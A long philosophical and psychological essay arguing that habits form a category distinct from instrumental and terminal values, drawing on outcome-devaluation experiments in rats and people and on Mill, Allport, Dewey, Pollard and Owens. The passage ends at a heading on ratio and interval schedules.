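# Habits as a third category between instrumental and terminal values

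## Three explanations of behaviour that outlives its purpose

A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers directly, without the agent considering what the response will bring about. Psychologists contrast it with goal-directed action, which an agent chooses because it expects a certain outcome and now wants that outcome. Philosophers and AI researchers tend to start from what an agent values. Something has terminal value for an agent if the agent values it for its own sake, and instrumental value if the agent values it only because it expects it to lead to something else it values. When an agent keeps doing something after the purpose that produced the behaviour has gone, the behaviour no longer seems to be a means to anything. The agent may now value it for its own sake, but it may also be acting out of habit, without valuing the behaviour as either a means or an end.

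Suppose a retired bus driver still gets up at five. An early shift required it for thirty years, but nothing requires it now. This needs some explanation, because most people wake later once they retire. Myllyntausta and Stenholm (2018), in *Sleep Before and After Retirement*, describe a study in which retired people slept 15 minutes longer than people still in full-time work one year after retiring, and 22 minutes longer after three years. They also went to bed and woke later. Those figures were self-reported, but *Socio-economic position and changes in 24-h movement behaviors during the retirement transition* reports a similar change measured with motion sensors. Average sleep rose by 15 minutes a day, from 433 minutes, in the year after retirement.

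A man who used to get up at five to reach the depot on time may still do so after he stops working there. He may have come to value being up at that hour for its own sake, a change that the psychologist Gordon Allport called functional autonomy. He may instead have a habit, in which the dark bedroom and the click of the heating trigger the old routine before he thinks about why he is getting up. He need not enjoy it. Or getting up may still be a means to an end that an observer has failed to notice, such as talking to his daughter in New Zealand when she has time.

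The driver's age may partly explain his early rising. *Aging and activity patterns* reports a trend toward earlier waking in older people, though its groups aged 51 to 70 and 71 to 80 woke at similar times. But an early body clock explains only why he wakes early, not why he gets up when he could now stay in bed.

### What the terms cover

Writers on value have several phrases for nearly the same idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes intrinsic value as the value something has "in itself", "for its own sake" or "as such", and the EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* notes that some people call it terminal value. Moral philosophers usually want to know which things really have such value, but with the driver the question is only what he actually values, wisely or not. Agents can differ in their terminal values. A hedonist may treat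 happiness as the terminal goal, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out, while a deontologist may put following a moral law above everything else.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines instrumental goals in the typical way, as goals that the agent does not value directly but pursues in order to achieve another goal. By contrast, Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes habits as behaviours that the agent performs in response to cues, without the goal "in mind". On the usual account, the agent has learned a stimulus-response association, which links a situation to a response without representing the outcome.

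A habit can still be useful. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, give the example of reaching for a seatbelt. The habit serves safety, and the driver may care a lot about safety, but on their view the driver doesn't have to think of safety, consciously or unconsciously, each time. They call such habits goal-aligned rather than goal-dependent. So a behaviour's benefit to an agent is poor evidence that the agent does it for that benefit.

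The boundary is not sharp either. In *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, Eder and Dignath (2019) imagine that Tom takes a beer from the fridge when he gets home. If he drinks to get drunk, another drink of the same strength will do. If he drinks from habit, the time and place matter, and he would not have had the beer somewhere else. They treat this as a difference of degree, in how closely an action follows its context and how closely it follows its outcome. They also separate near outcomes from distant ones. Tom may pay no attention to how the beer tastes, even though drinking it is part of an evening that serves his wish to enjoy his time off. The same act can therefore be a habit with respect to its immediate result and part of something he does on purpose.

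### Value as a number

"Value" has a different meaning in the mathematics of learning, which research on habits often draws on. In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that brought more reward. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) illustrates one form of this with a dog that gets a treat whenever it obeys, and so obeys more often, even after the treats stop.

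Formally, a reward is a number attached to a state or event, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Generative models of living development* reserves the word "policy" for technical uses like this and warns against applying it to every stable tendency. That warning applies here because a policy specifies what an agent does but not why. The driver's policy includes "At five, get up" under all three explanations.

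Value, in this setting, is roughly the reward that an agent can expect to collect from a given state onwards. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, define the value of a state *s* as the expected sum of *r*(*S*ₜ) − *r*\* over all later steps *t*, starting from *s* and following the best policy. Here *r*(*S*ₜ) is the reward at step *t* and *r*\* is the best achievable average reward per step. (They discount later steps slightly and let the discount shrink to nothing, so that the sum makes sense.)

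Their example has three states. An agent waits in a "common" state, where the reward is 0, and has a small chance of leaving at each step. When it leaves, it passes through an "instrumental" state with a reward of −1, reaches a "terminal" state with a large reward, and then returns to the common state. Suppose the large reward is 20 and the chance of leaving is one in fifteen. The agent then earns 19 per round, and a round takes 17 steps on average, so the average reward per step, *r*\*, is about 1.1. The instrumental state's value is about 16.8 higher than the common state's, and the terminal state's is about 18.9 higher. The instrumental state has the lowest reward of the three, but its value is close to the terminal state's because it leads there.

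Marklund and colleagues let the reward function stand for a person's terminal goals. On that reading the numbers correspond to ends and means, but they need not do so in general. A learner can store a high score for an action, based on past reward, and keep acting on that score after the outcome has lost its worth. Such a score is called a cached value, and in some computational models habits consist of exactly these values. An agent can therefore have a high cached "value" for something it does not care about at all. The driver, for example, could have one for getting up at five even though he does not value getting up then.

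### How a devaluation test works

Persistence alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Marklund and colleagues make a similar point about a single choice. When Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, an AI assistant watching her cannot tell whether she prefers the taste or is looking after her health. One could add a third possibility, that she takes the vegetables because she has taken them at every lunch for ten years. The same difficulty arises with machines. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a key still influenced a language model agent's behaviour after the experimenters had removed the door it opened.

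Psychologists' main tool for investigating this further is outcome devaluation, which makes a reward unwanted after training and then checks whether the trained action declines. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, call it the gold standard. Bouton describes the standard version with rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Later, away from the lever, it eats the same pellets and then receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it sick, so it comes to reject the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and injections on separate days and forms no aversion. The experimenter then returns the lever and compares how often the two groups press it.

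This last stage is an extinction test, in which pressing the lever delivers no pellets, so the rat can rely only on what it learned before. If each press still brought a pellet, a rat with the aversion would learn during the test that pressing now leads to something nasty. That experience could directly weaken the response, even in a rat that had never known what the lever was for. In an extinction test, the rat never presses the lever and then gets a pellet it dislikes. If it still presses less than the control rats, it must be combining two things it learned separately, that pressing gives pellets and that pellets are now bad. An action that depends on this combination is goal-directed. A rat with only a stimulus-response association has nothing to combine and should press as much as the controls do. Both groups will slow down as the test goes on because pressing is no longer rewarded,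 so the result is measured by comparing the groups.

The same logic works with milder methods. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the experimenters let mice eat their fill for 45 minutes before measuring unrewarded presses. On one day the mice ate the flavour of food they had been working for, and on another day a different flavour. They were equally full on both days, so a general loss of appetite could not explain a difference in pressing. Rafei and colleagues tested people and showed a question mark in place of the usual outcome picture, again to prevent new learning.

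In a companion test, contingency degradation, experimenters break or reverse the link between an action and its reward and check whether the action declines. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, count an action as goal-directed only if it responds to both kinds of change. The driver's retirement is a rough version of both tests. Getting up at five would still get him to the depot by six, but being there has lost its value and his income no longer depends on it. He still gets up at five, so by the ordinary reading of these tests, doing so is a habit.

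### What to expect under each explanation

The top row of the table shows that this reading is hasty. The other rows describe changes that could better distinguish the explanations.

| Change | New terminal value on the activity | Habit | Instrumental value, purpose missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original outcome loses its worth | Behaviour continues | Behaviour continues, at least in extinction | Behaviour continues, unless the missed purpose depends on that outcome |
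| The cue disappears | The agent makes another occasion for it | Behaviour weakens, or becomes goal-directed again | Behaviour continues while the purpose still matters |
| The usual route closes | The agent finds another way to do the same thing | The agent starts along the old route, then stops or has to think | The agent takes any route to the purpose, including a different activity |
| The behaviour becomes costly | Behaviour continues until the cost exceeds what the activity is worth to the agent | Behaviour continues until the agent meets the cost or deliberately overrides the response | Behaviour continues until the cost exceeds what the purpose is worth, or a cheaper means turns up |
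| The agent could seek out a chance to do it | The agent seeks it, and gives something up for it | The agent does not seek it | The agent seeks it only if the purpose requires it |

The row on cues has some experimental backing. Bouton reports that after rats had formed a lever-pressing habit in one chamber, devaluing the food reduced their pressing again when experimenters tested them in another. *Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change* lists disrupting the cues in a person's surroundings as one way to change a habit. For the driver, the obvious test would be a fortnight in his sister's spare room, though this would not remove every possible cue, because the time of day can itself act as one.

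The best way to reveal a purpose that an observer has missed is to block the usual route to it. Wood and colleagues describe a professor who walks up to the doorway he has used for years, although he knows that builders have closed it, and only then turns toward another entrance. They attribute the false start to habit and the detour to goal pursuit. Goals allow substitutes, so a hungry person who wants comfort may choose pizza, fried chicken or pie. If the driver gets up for the phone call and his daughter suggests talking in the evening instead, we would expect him to start sleeping in, but not if he values being up at dawn for its own sake.

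Stopping a behaviour when it has bad consequences is weaker evidence for any one explanation than it seems, since bad enough consequences should stop it under all three. The explanations may differ in when the behaviour stops. Balleine and Dezfouli note that even heavily trained actions, which persist in extinction after the outcome is devalued, decline quickly once pressing delivers the unwanted outcome. An agent acting on its values should respond when it hears about the consequences, whereas a habit may continue until the agent experiences them. But people can also override a habit when warned, so a prompt response to a warning does not rule out habit.

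The prediction about seeking follows from the definitions more than from any experiment. A link from a situation to a response gives the agent no reason to bring the situation about, so it can't explain why somebody would book the dawn ferry for the pleasure of being up early. Even so, one habitual act can cue the next, and a chain of them may lead to an outcome that looks like a goal. Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the habit-goal interface*, also argue that people can infer goals from their own habits. A man who notices that he is always up at five may decide that he must love the early morning, and begin to act on that belief. If asked why he gets up then, he may therefore cite a terminal value that had no part in starting the behaviour.

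### Why failing a devaluation test leaves the question open

Devaluation tests are much more informative when the behaviour changes than when it doesn't. In *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, De Houwer (2019) accepts that if the behaviour drops after devaluation, it is fairly safe to infer a goal. If it doesn't drop, the devaluation may have been too weak, the sample may have been too small, or the experimenters may have devalued the wrong outcome. Balleine and Dezfouli similarly object that calling the behaviour habitual treats the lack of a difference between groups as a positive finding. A confused or forgetful animal would produce the same result.

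Some of these faults are practical. In experiments, people ate a snack until they were full and then kept pressing a key for more of it. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some of them may have wanted the food for later or pressed out of boredom. Better devaluation can deal with much of that. Devaluing the wrong outcome is a deeper problem. *Kicking the habit* (De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues, 2018) argues that a test is valid only if it targets the outcomes that might control the behaviour. For a terminally valued activity, the relevant outcome is the activity itself.

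De Houwer's discussion of cinema popcorn comes close to this case. In a well-known study, people who often ate popcorn at the cinema went on eating it when it was stale, while people who seldom ate it stopped. The usual interpretation is habit. De Houwer replies that for the regulars a film may be incomplete without popcorn, so that eating it has "merit as such" even when it tastes bad. On his account, eating popcorn is a means to a complete cinematic experience or a part of it. One could go slightly further and suppose that the regulars value eating popcorn at the cinema for its own sake. That value would not depend on how the popcorn tasted. Similarly, a rat that had come to like pressing levers would appear to press them out of habit.

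To tell the two apart, one would have to devalue the activity itself. Suppose the driver comes to dislike being up in the dark, has no call to make and wants to sleep until seven, but still finds himself in the kitchen at ten past five. He no longer wants to get up, either for its own sake or as a means to something else, so habit is the natural explanation.

Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, argue that when a behaviour persists without its original goal, it has probably become attached to a different one. Wood and colleagues answer that nobody can refute this in practice, because however many goals an experimenter rules out, someone can suggest another. That objection seems right when the goal is unspecified, and it applies equally to unspecified terminal values. "He just values it" can explain any persistent behaviour until somebody says what he would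 give up for it. The objection is weaker when the critic names the goal beforehand. De Houwer and colleagues did this with a laboratory game in which players pressed keys for pictures of fruit that earned points. Changing the value of the points altered responding where changing the value of the fruit had not. De Houwer also concedes that if further studies fail to support the proposed goal, one should accept that the behaviour is habitual. The wider argument has continued, and *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits* replies that Wood and colleagues dismissed goal-directed explanations too easily.

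## Philosophical arguments for a category of habit

John Stuart Mill described both the growth of a new terminal value and the force of habit in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He argued that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, and he used habit to answer an objection.

### Mill on desire and will

Mill accepts that people want things besides happiness for their own sake, such as virtue or money, and explains how this happens. Money, he says, has no more natural appeal than a heap of shiny pebbles. People first want it for what it will buy, but after long associating it with those things, some come to want it for itself. Mill notes that the desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing while a person loses interest in everything it could buy. Money has then become part of that person's happiness, as music is for a music lover. He gives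 much the same account of how power, fame and virtue start with instrumental value and acquire terminal value.

One can recognise such a change, Mill says, by whether the person is happy to have the thing and unhappy to go without it. On his view, someone who took no pleasure in being good and felt no pain at falling short would not love virtue, and could want it only for the benefits it brought.

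The objection is that people of settled good character often do the right thing without any thought of pleasure, and carry on even when the pleasure has faded or the pain outweighs it. They seem to be pursuing an end that is no part of their happiness. Mill agrees that people behave like this, but he says they are moved by will, which is different from desire. Will grows out of desire and can later separate from it, so that we may "will from habit what we no longer desire for itself".

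He describes three ways in which this happens. Someone may act without being aware of it and notice only afterwards. They may knowingly choose an action out of habit, against their considered preference, as people often do with harmful indulgences. Or their habitual choice may carry out an intention they still have, as with people of settled virtue and anyone who steadily pursues a fixed end.

Harmful indulgences are the best evidence for separating habit from value, because the person would rather not do what he is doing. Even here, a critic could say that a drinker has a strong desire for the drink and a weaker one to stop. Acting without noticing is weaker evidence, since people can pursue a goal without attending to it. The virtuous person is hardest to fit into the category. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill, John Stuart (1806–73)* (2005), John Skorupski quotes an earlier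 remark of Mill's that "a habit of willing is commonly called a purpose", and explains that Mill counted purposes, alongside likings and aversions, among the causes of what people do. But a purpose can be flexible. A man with the settled purpose of paying his debts will find another way to send the money when the post office closes. This is very different from a response triggered by a situation, so Mill's "habit" includes much that a psychologist would call goal-directed.

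Mill has a further reason to keep habit and desire apart. He holds that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. If people desired whatever they kept on doing, every entrenched routine would be evidence of something good. Mill avoids this conclusion by denying that the result of habit can be presumed intrinsically good. He applies this even to the confirmed will to do right, which Kant had treated as good in itself. Mill values that will as a means, because others need to rely on us and we need to rely on ourselves, and feelings of pleasure and pain are too unsteady to make us reliable until habit supports them.

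Someone can accept Mill's distinction between will and desire while rejecting his claim that people desire only happiness. The distinction may seem too convenient for Mill, since it removes exactly the cases that would refute that claim. It is also complicated by his view that we sometimes desire a thing only because we habitually will it. If he is right, the fact that a person wants to do what they always do doesn't show whether the want sustains the habit or the reverse. To find out, one would have to see which of them survived a long interruption.

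### Whether a practised skill becomes a motive

Mill's account doesn't explain why association with pleasant things can turn money into an end for a miser but usually doesn't do the same for his walk to the bank, which has the same associations. Psychologists argued about this difference in the early twentieth century, and *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) reviews the dispute.

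The idea began with Robert Woodworth, who proposed in 1918 that "mechanisms" can become "drives". A mechanism is any course of behaviour that brings about an adjustment, and a drive is the neural process that starts such behaviour. A hungry animal has to do many things before it can eat, and at first hunger motivates all of them. Woodworth thought that some of these preliminary steps eventually become motivating in themselves. The animal or person then wants activities and objects that no longer have anything to do with hunger.

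William McDougall, who believed that all motivation ultimately comes from a few inborn instincts, objected in 1920 to the idea that practice turns mechanisms into drives. He argued that if it did, the most practised mechanisms should drive us hardest. Adults have been walking, talking and dressing for decades, yet these skills don't seem to supply any motive of their own, since people walk in order to get somewhere.

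Allport thought this objection ruled out Woodworth's wording, so he proposed a revision. He argued that perfected skills and automatic habits have no driving power, but unfinished ones do. A child who is learning to dress will do it for its own sake, and a new driver has a real urge to master the car. Once the skill is automatic, the person uses it only to serve some other motive. Allport connected this with experiments on interrupted tasks, in which people remembered unfinished tasks better than finished ones and returned to them even against considerable opposition. On this account, an interest can last a lifetime because it is never finished, as when a scholar still has more to learn or a craftsman could still make a better joint.

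In a footnote, Allport admits that some people seem to enjoy walking or talking for its own sake. The admission is awkward because walking and talking were among McDougall's examples, and these people learned to do both long ago.

Allport's other human examples do not fit the repair very well either. One is a former sailor, now a rich banker, who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for it. Allport says that the longing may even grow stronger as the man gets further from his old need for wages. The man already knew how to sail, so it is hard to see what is unfinished. Another example is the workman who cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, although nobody would mind and it would pay better. Allport could say that the workman's skill is never perfect, but the workman is refusing to drop a standard that he reached years ago. The miser fits better, since there is always more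 money to save. In all these cases, though, the natural description is that the man has come to value something for its own sake, and whether he has perfected a skill seems irrelevant.

Allport's animal examples look quite different:

- Rats that had learned a task when hungry often performed it after eating their fill.
- Rats that had learned a long, difficult path kept using it for a time, even after they had learned a short, easy one to the same place.
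- An experimenter put collodion, a sticky solution, on rats' ears, and the rats took to cleaning them. They were still making a great many cleaning movements a month after the experiment began, when a microscope showed no irritation.

By Allport's own argument, a path that a rat has mastered should have lost any power to drive it. Yet he concludes from these studies that old and useless habits have considerable power in their own right. The two claims conflict unless "power" means something different in each. A simpler explanation is that the familiar starting point triggers the familiar turns, and the rat does not want the long path. This also answers McDougall better than Allport does, because a perfected routine can continue without becoming a motive. For example, someone who has moved house and walks to his old address by habit does not crave the walk.

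Some of the evidence for a category of habit has other possible explanations. Allport mentions an industrial finding that workers who sped up for special incentives kept the faster pace after employers withdrew them. He calls this a habit, but the workers might have adopted a new standard for a day's work, or worried about how slowing down would look.

In *Pattern and Growth in Personality* (1961), Allport divided functional autonomy into two kinds. Perseverative autonomy covers repetitive, self-sustaining behaviour such as routines, addictions and the persisting acts of laboratory animals. Propriate autonomy covers the interests, values and commitments that belong to a person's sense of self, which he called the proprium. The rats' behaviour is perseverative and the workman's is propriate, so the division comes close to the one between habit and terminal value. Addiction, however, does not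 fit. In 1937 Allport had quoted a confined alcoholic who, after months without a drink, still had fierce cravings every three weeks. The man badly wanted something, and a habit, understood as a link from a situation to a response, does not amount to wanting.

John Dewey would have questioned McDougall's choice of examples. *The Habitual Conception of Action and Social Theory* describes habit as a basic concept, and possibly the basic one, in American pragmatism, the tradition Dewey belonged to. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he argued that skills such as walking and typing mislead us into picturing habits as tools that lie in a box until we decide to use them. He thought bad habits give a truer picture, because they have a hold on us and make us do things we have resolved not to do. Dewey concluded that all habits are demands for certain kinds of activity, and that together they make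 up the self. If he is right, a habit is an urge to act and not only a response to a cue. But his examples of bad habits include drinking and gambling, which are attractive in themselves, and it isn't clear how much of their hold comes from repetition. A less enjoyable habit, such as always taking the same seat in a meeting, seems to make much weaker demands.

### Explaining an action by a habit

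Later philosophers approached habit through the explanation of action. Since Donald Davidson's work in the 1960s, many have held that we explain an action by giving the agent's reason for it, which consists of a desire and a belief that the action will help satisfy it. On this view, a person who fills the kettle "out of habit" really does it because she wants tea. Pollard (2002), in *Habits in action*, argues that this leaves out a kind of explanation that people use all the time. His *Explaining Actions With Habits* (2006) gives as examples filling the kettle in the morning, driving past a turning one meant to take, and biting one's nails. We explain each of these by pointing to a pattern of behaviour that repetition has made automatic.

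Pollard's main argument is that habits are neither beliefs nor desires. A woman can have a habit of biting her nails when she is nervous while believing that she shouldn't and wishing that she didn't. If the habit were itself a belief that she should bite them, or a desire to do so, Pollard thinks that we would have to accuse her of a kind of incoherence merely for trying to break it. This seems right about belief but is less convincing about desire, because people often want two incompatible things without being incoherent in any troubling way.

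His stronger point is that a habit explains an action without giving the agent a reason to do it. Having bitten her nails for years gives someone no reason to bite them again. A teacher who notices that he always marks too harshly has, if anything, a more urgent reason to stop. Terminal value is different because an agent who values an activity for its own sake sees it as worth doing.

Pollard also notes that a person normally has special authority about what she believes and wants, but that the people who live with her may know her habits better than she does. They see the behaviour again and again, and she can be surprised to hear about it. He still distinguishes habits from reflexes and compulsions, because an agent can stop a habitual action. This is why we blame the British driver who comes off the ferry at Calais and keeps to the left.

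Alvin Goldman tried to explain habits in terms of belief and desire. He describes calling one number so often that, when he means to call another that starts with the same digits, he goes on to dial the next digit of the old number. Goldman says that habit gives him a momentary want to dial that digit, so every movement still comes from a want. Pollard replies that the only reason to believe in this want is that Goldman's theory requires it. Someone who does not want to call the old number, he argues, does not want to dial that digit either. Even if the want existed, it would make sense of the action however it arose, so the habit would play no part in the explanation.

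Goldman may be right about other cases, since some habits do come with a felt urge. But such an urge would still be very different from a terminal value, because someone with an urge to dial a five would not go looking for a telephone in order to do it.

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. She thought "for no particular reason" was a good answer to this question, just as "none" is a good answer to the question of how much money one has in one's pocket. So a person can act intentionally, rather than merely twitch, without acting for the sake of anything further. The answer also doesn't suggest that the person values the activity itself, as "I just enjoy it" would. But it suits a single idle doodle as well as a habit, so it doesn't distinguish habits from other purposeless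 actions.

Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, argues against the view that anyone who acts intentionally must see some good in the action. He offers examples in which habit alone leads somebody to choose. Chris arrives at a beach in his swimming trunks and finds that nearly everyone is naked. He sees no advantage in keeping the trunks on and would not be embarrassed to take them off, but he thinks "I don't go naked in public" and keeps them on. At a party, an author asks Sarah what she thought of a chapter that she disliked. The truth will hurt him, won't improve the book and may harm her career, but she tells him anyway because that is what she does. We would be baffled by a man who ate sawdust while seeing no point in it, but Chris and Sarah don't baffle us, and Owens thinks that their habits explain why.

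Owens requires that the agent acquired the habit by choosing the action on several occasions and that she can still choose it knowingly, which distinguishes these habits from a rat's habit of pressing a lever. He cites Mill's remarks on habitual volition as a precedent. Value also has a role in his account. He says Sarah's action makes sense provided she does not judge truthfulness worthless, and it helps that a person might value truthfulness for its own sake. A critic could reply that Sarah then has the terminal value of being an honest person and acts on it at the party. Owens would answer that she does not reason from the value of honesty to the value of this particular remark, and that she can avoid judging honesty worthless without valuing it, since she need never have thought about it. That seems correct, but it makes Chris a better example than Sarah, since most people who refuse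 to lie even when telling the truth hurts them do care about honesty.

Hornett (2023), in *The Force of Habit*, objects to the idea that habit can move people to act without their seeing anything good in the action. He argues that the force of habit is a feeling of familiarity, and that familiarity gives a reason to act. For example, Bert always has lunch at the same diner. Other cafés may be better, but he knows what he will get at the diner, so going there is less risky. He may have stronger reasons to go elsewhere, but "an outweighed reason is still a reason". If Hornett is right, no habit is completely without value to the agent.

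Bert values the safety of a known option, though, so he should be equally content with a second diner that he knew just as well. He need not care about this one for its own sake. Hornett's view also has more trouble explaining slips. The man who dials the wrong digit may have some background sense of familiarity, as Hornett would probably say, but it is hard to believe that he dials it because it seems safer.

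Arpaly and Schroeder argue in *In Praise of Desire* that to act for a reason is to act on an intrinsic desire, meaning a desire for something for its own sake. Such a desire is a brain state that commonly causes impulses to act but also shapes what a person feels, notices and learns. They tie it to the brain's dopamine-based reward system and treat neither action nor pleasure as essential to it. If valuing something involves this kind of desire, then a bare tendency to repeat an action falls well short of valuing it.

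Arpaly and Schroeder use the distinction between habit and desire to explain why we partly excuse addicts. A parent who leaves an infant in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine seems slightly less wicked than one who does it to watch a football match. They suggest that the addict's desire for the drug is weaker than his behaviour implies, in part because habit drives much of that behaviour. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *In Praise of Desire* objects that purely habitual behaviours such as tics are fairly easy to stop once a person notices them, but noticing an addiction does little to weaken it. Nor do we think better of cruelty because it has become habitual. These are good reasons to doubt that addiction is mainly habit, but they don't undermine the distinction between habit and desire. They rely on it, since the reviewer assumes that a habit without a desire behind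 it should give way fairly easily.

### The reply that habits serve a standing intention

Many philosophers would reply that a habit carries out one of the agent's lasting ends or intentions, much as Kruglanski and Szumowska hold that habits serve goals.

The theory of policies, as Owens sets it out, offers a model for the idea. A woman resolves to run every lunchtime for the sake of her health. When it rains, she does not reconsider whether running is worthwhile, because the point of a resolution is to spare her that effort and protect her from temptation. She runs because she has decided to, and her health is still the reason she runs, even though she need not think about it.

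Owens replies that a policy, unlike a habit, stops making sense when the original reason for it disappears. Suppose a woman took up running to add five years to her life and then learns that it is more likely to give her a seizure. If she still runs "as a matter of policy", her behaviour no longer makes sense. A habit can survive such a discovery because it may never have rested on one reason. Owens imagines a man who walks on Monday because the sun is shining, on Tuesday to take his mind off work, and on Wednesday to escape a family row. By Friday he is in the habit of a daily walk. He never decided to walk every day, so his habit does not carry out a decision.

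A defender of standing intentions could say that the man formed one by Friday without noticing. This is possible, but it needs more support than the fact that he keeps walking. The clearest cases against this defence are habits that conflict with what the agent intends, as with the driver at Calais, who means to keep right. The lecture notes Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science also cite an experiment in which students who often went to the campus stadium raised their voices when they saw a picture of it, although they had no new wish to speak loudly. A standing intention cannot explain behaviour that conflicts with it or has no bearing on it.

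But these are mostly slips, which people correct quickly. They show that a habit can run without the support of an intention for a few seconds, but not that it could do so every morning for years. One could reasonably accept that habits can run by themselves and also that most long-lived ones have some purpose keeping them in place, if only because people tend to drop the ones that get in their way. Kalis and Ometto, who defend an approach based on Anscombe's, argue only that a substantial share of habitual behaviour is intentional and done for reasons, which leaves room for some that isn't.

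A single action can also have both kinds of explanation. Hornett describes a boss, Clyde, who fires someone whenever he loses his temper. One day he gets angry, thinks briefly about whom to fire, and picks Alex, whom he dislikes most. Habit explains why he fired someone, and dislike explains why he chose Alex. The notes on *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, reach a similar position from experiments in which rats pressed a lever less, but did not stop, after the food lost its value. The notes apply the terms "habitual" and "goal-directed" to the processes behind an action, and both kinds of process may guide the same press.

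### Signs that separate a habit from a value

No one of these writers lists all four, but together they suggest four things to look for when a behaviour has lost its original purpose: whether the agent endorses it, whether he feels a loss when something prevents it, how inventive he is in finding ways to do it, and whether he seeks out opportunities for it.

Mill's harmful indulgences and Pollard's nail-biter both involve acting without endorsement. When someone sincerely wishes he did not do something and sees nothing good in it, we have some reason to think he does it from habit, though an addict may also wish to be free of a desire that is real. Endorsement is weaker evidence that an action is not habitual. Chris and Sarah are content with their habits, and Owens's account requires only that they not condemn them. People also approve of many routines simply because the routines are their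 own. If Pollard is right that others often know a person's habits better than she does, her own explanation of them also deserves some caution.

Mill said that a person who wants money for itself is unhappy when he fails to get it. Allport gives a gentler example, a professional hostess who at first only pretends to enjoy her role, then grows fond of it and is unhappy when she loses it. But disrupting a routine can also be unpleasant. Hornett quotes a passage from Proust in which the young narrator receives a magic lantern for his bedroom. The change of lighting alone makes the room strange to him, and he feels as uneasy as he would in a hotel. He missed the old lighting because he was used to it, presumably not because he had any special love for it.

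The timing and duration of the feeling may help identify its source. Discomfort from a broken habit should be greatest where the person used to practise the habit, and should fade as a new routine takes over. Allport's sailor works in a city office and misses the sea more as the years pass. This fits a lasting attachment better than an interrupted routine, although Allport presents the sailor as a familiar type, not as someone he studied.

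Ingenuity distinguishes habits from values more sharply. Allport complained that theories built on stimulus and response could not explain why a motive, once aroused, overcomes obstacles and suppresses competing impulses. By contrast, the rats on the long path had a better route to the same place but didn't use it for a while. Ingenuity doesn't separate ends from means, however. A musician who goes to great trouble to find a practice room may love playing, or she may need to pass an audition. To tell which, one would have to see whether she still looked for a room after the audition.

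Hornett gives an example in which a habit seems to involve ingenuity. A man runs once a week, usually on Monday. One week he is busy on Monday, thinks about when else he could go, and runs on Tuesday. Hornett says that he runs on Tuesday out of habit. If a habit is a response that a situation triggers directly, habit can't fully explain the Tuesday run, because the usual situation never arose. The man rearranged his week to run, which suggests that he wanted to run, whether for his health or for its own sake.

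Allport disagreed with the behaviourists most about whether people seek out the situations in which they act. Edwin Holt had described an angler who had always gone fishing in the sun and wind of mild June days, so that similar weather in the city made the angler want to go fishing. Allport thought this left far too much to chance. He argued that an established interest selects the stimuli to which a person responds. He cited studies in which people with strong aesthetic interests reacted faster to words connected with those interests, and noticed and remembered more items about art when looking through a newspaper.

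This agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder's claim that intrinsic desires affect attention, but it is not yet evidence of seeking. An art dealer who has grown sick of pictures might still spot one across a crowded room, because years of work have trained his eye. Better evidence would be that the person gave something up to get to the situation. Suppose that Allport's banker takes three weeks of unpaid leave to crew on a cargo ship. Holt could point to a barometer on the office wall. But a change in the weather would then have to explain why the banker wrote to the shipping company, had a medical examination and took the train to the port, none of which he had done on a fine day before.

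## Animal experiments that devalue the reward

An experimenter can control how often a rat has pressed a lever, what each press has brought and how much the rat now values the food. This allows a much closer study of when an action stops depending on the reward that first produced it, though the rat can't report whether it endorses the action.

The first experiments suggested that pressing did not depend on the reward's current value. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, recount that the early outcome devaluation studies with freely pressing rats, published between 1974 and 1980, all failed to find an effect. Rats kept pressing after the food had lost its value, as one would expect if reward had simply strengthened the response.

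### Limited and extended training

In 1981, Adams and Dickinson succeeded in reducing rats' lever pressing by devaluing the reward. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, and gave them the other kind regardless of what they did. Then they removed the lever and made some rats ill after eating the pellets they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free ones, until the rats refused those pellets. They then returned the lever but gave no pellets for pressing it (an extinction test). The rats that refused the pellets they had worked for pressed less than the others.

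All the rats had been ill, and all now rejected a food they had eaten during training. The two groups differed only in whether pressing had produced that food, so the pressing was goal-directed.

In a 1982 study by Adams, some rats made 100 rewarded presses before devaluation and others made 500, according to *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011). After 100 presses, devaluing the food reduced pressing in the extinction test. After 500, the rats pressed just as much whether or not the food had been devalued. This is the classic evidence that practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit. But it doesn't show that repeating the action caused the change, because the rats that pressed more also ate five times as many pellets.

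Adams himself suggested an explanation that does not require a habit. At first a rat may expect food with a particular taste and texture, but after hundreds of pellets it may expect only something good. Illness puts the rat off a particular taste, so if the rat no longer has that taste in mind when it presses, the illness will not affect its pressing, even though it still presses for a reward. This is a version of De Houwer's worry that experimenters may devalue the wrong outcome.

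### Ratio and interval schedules

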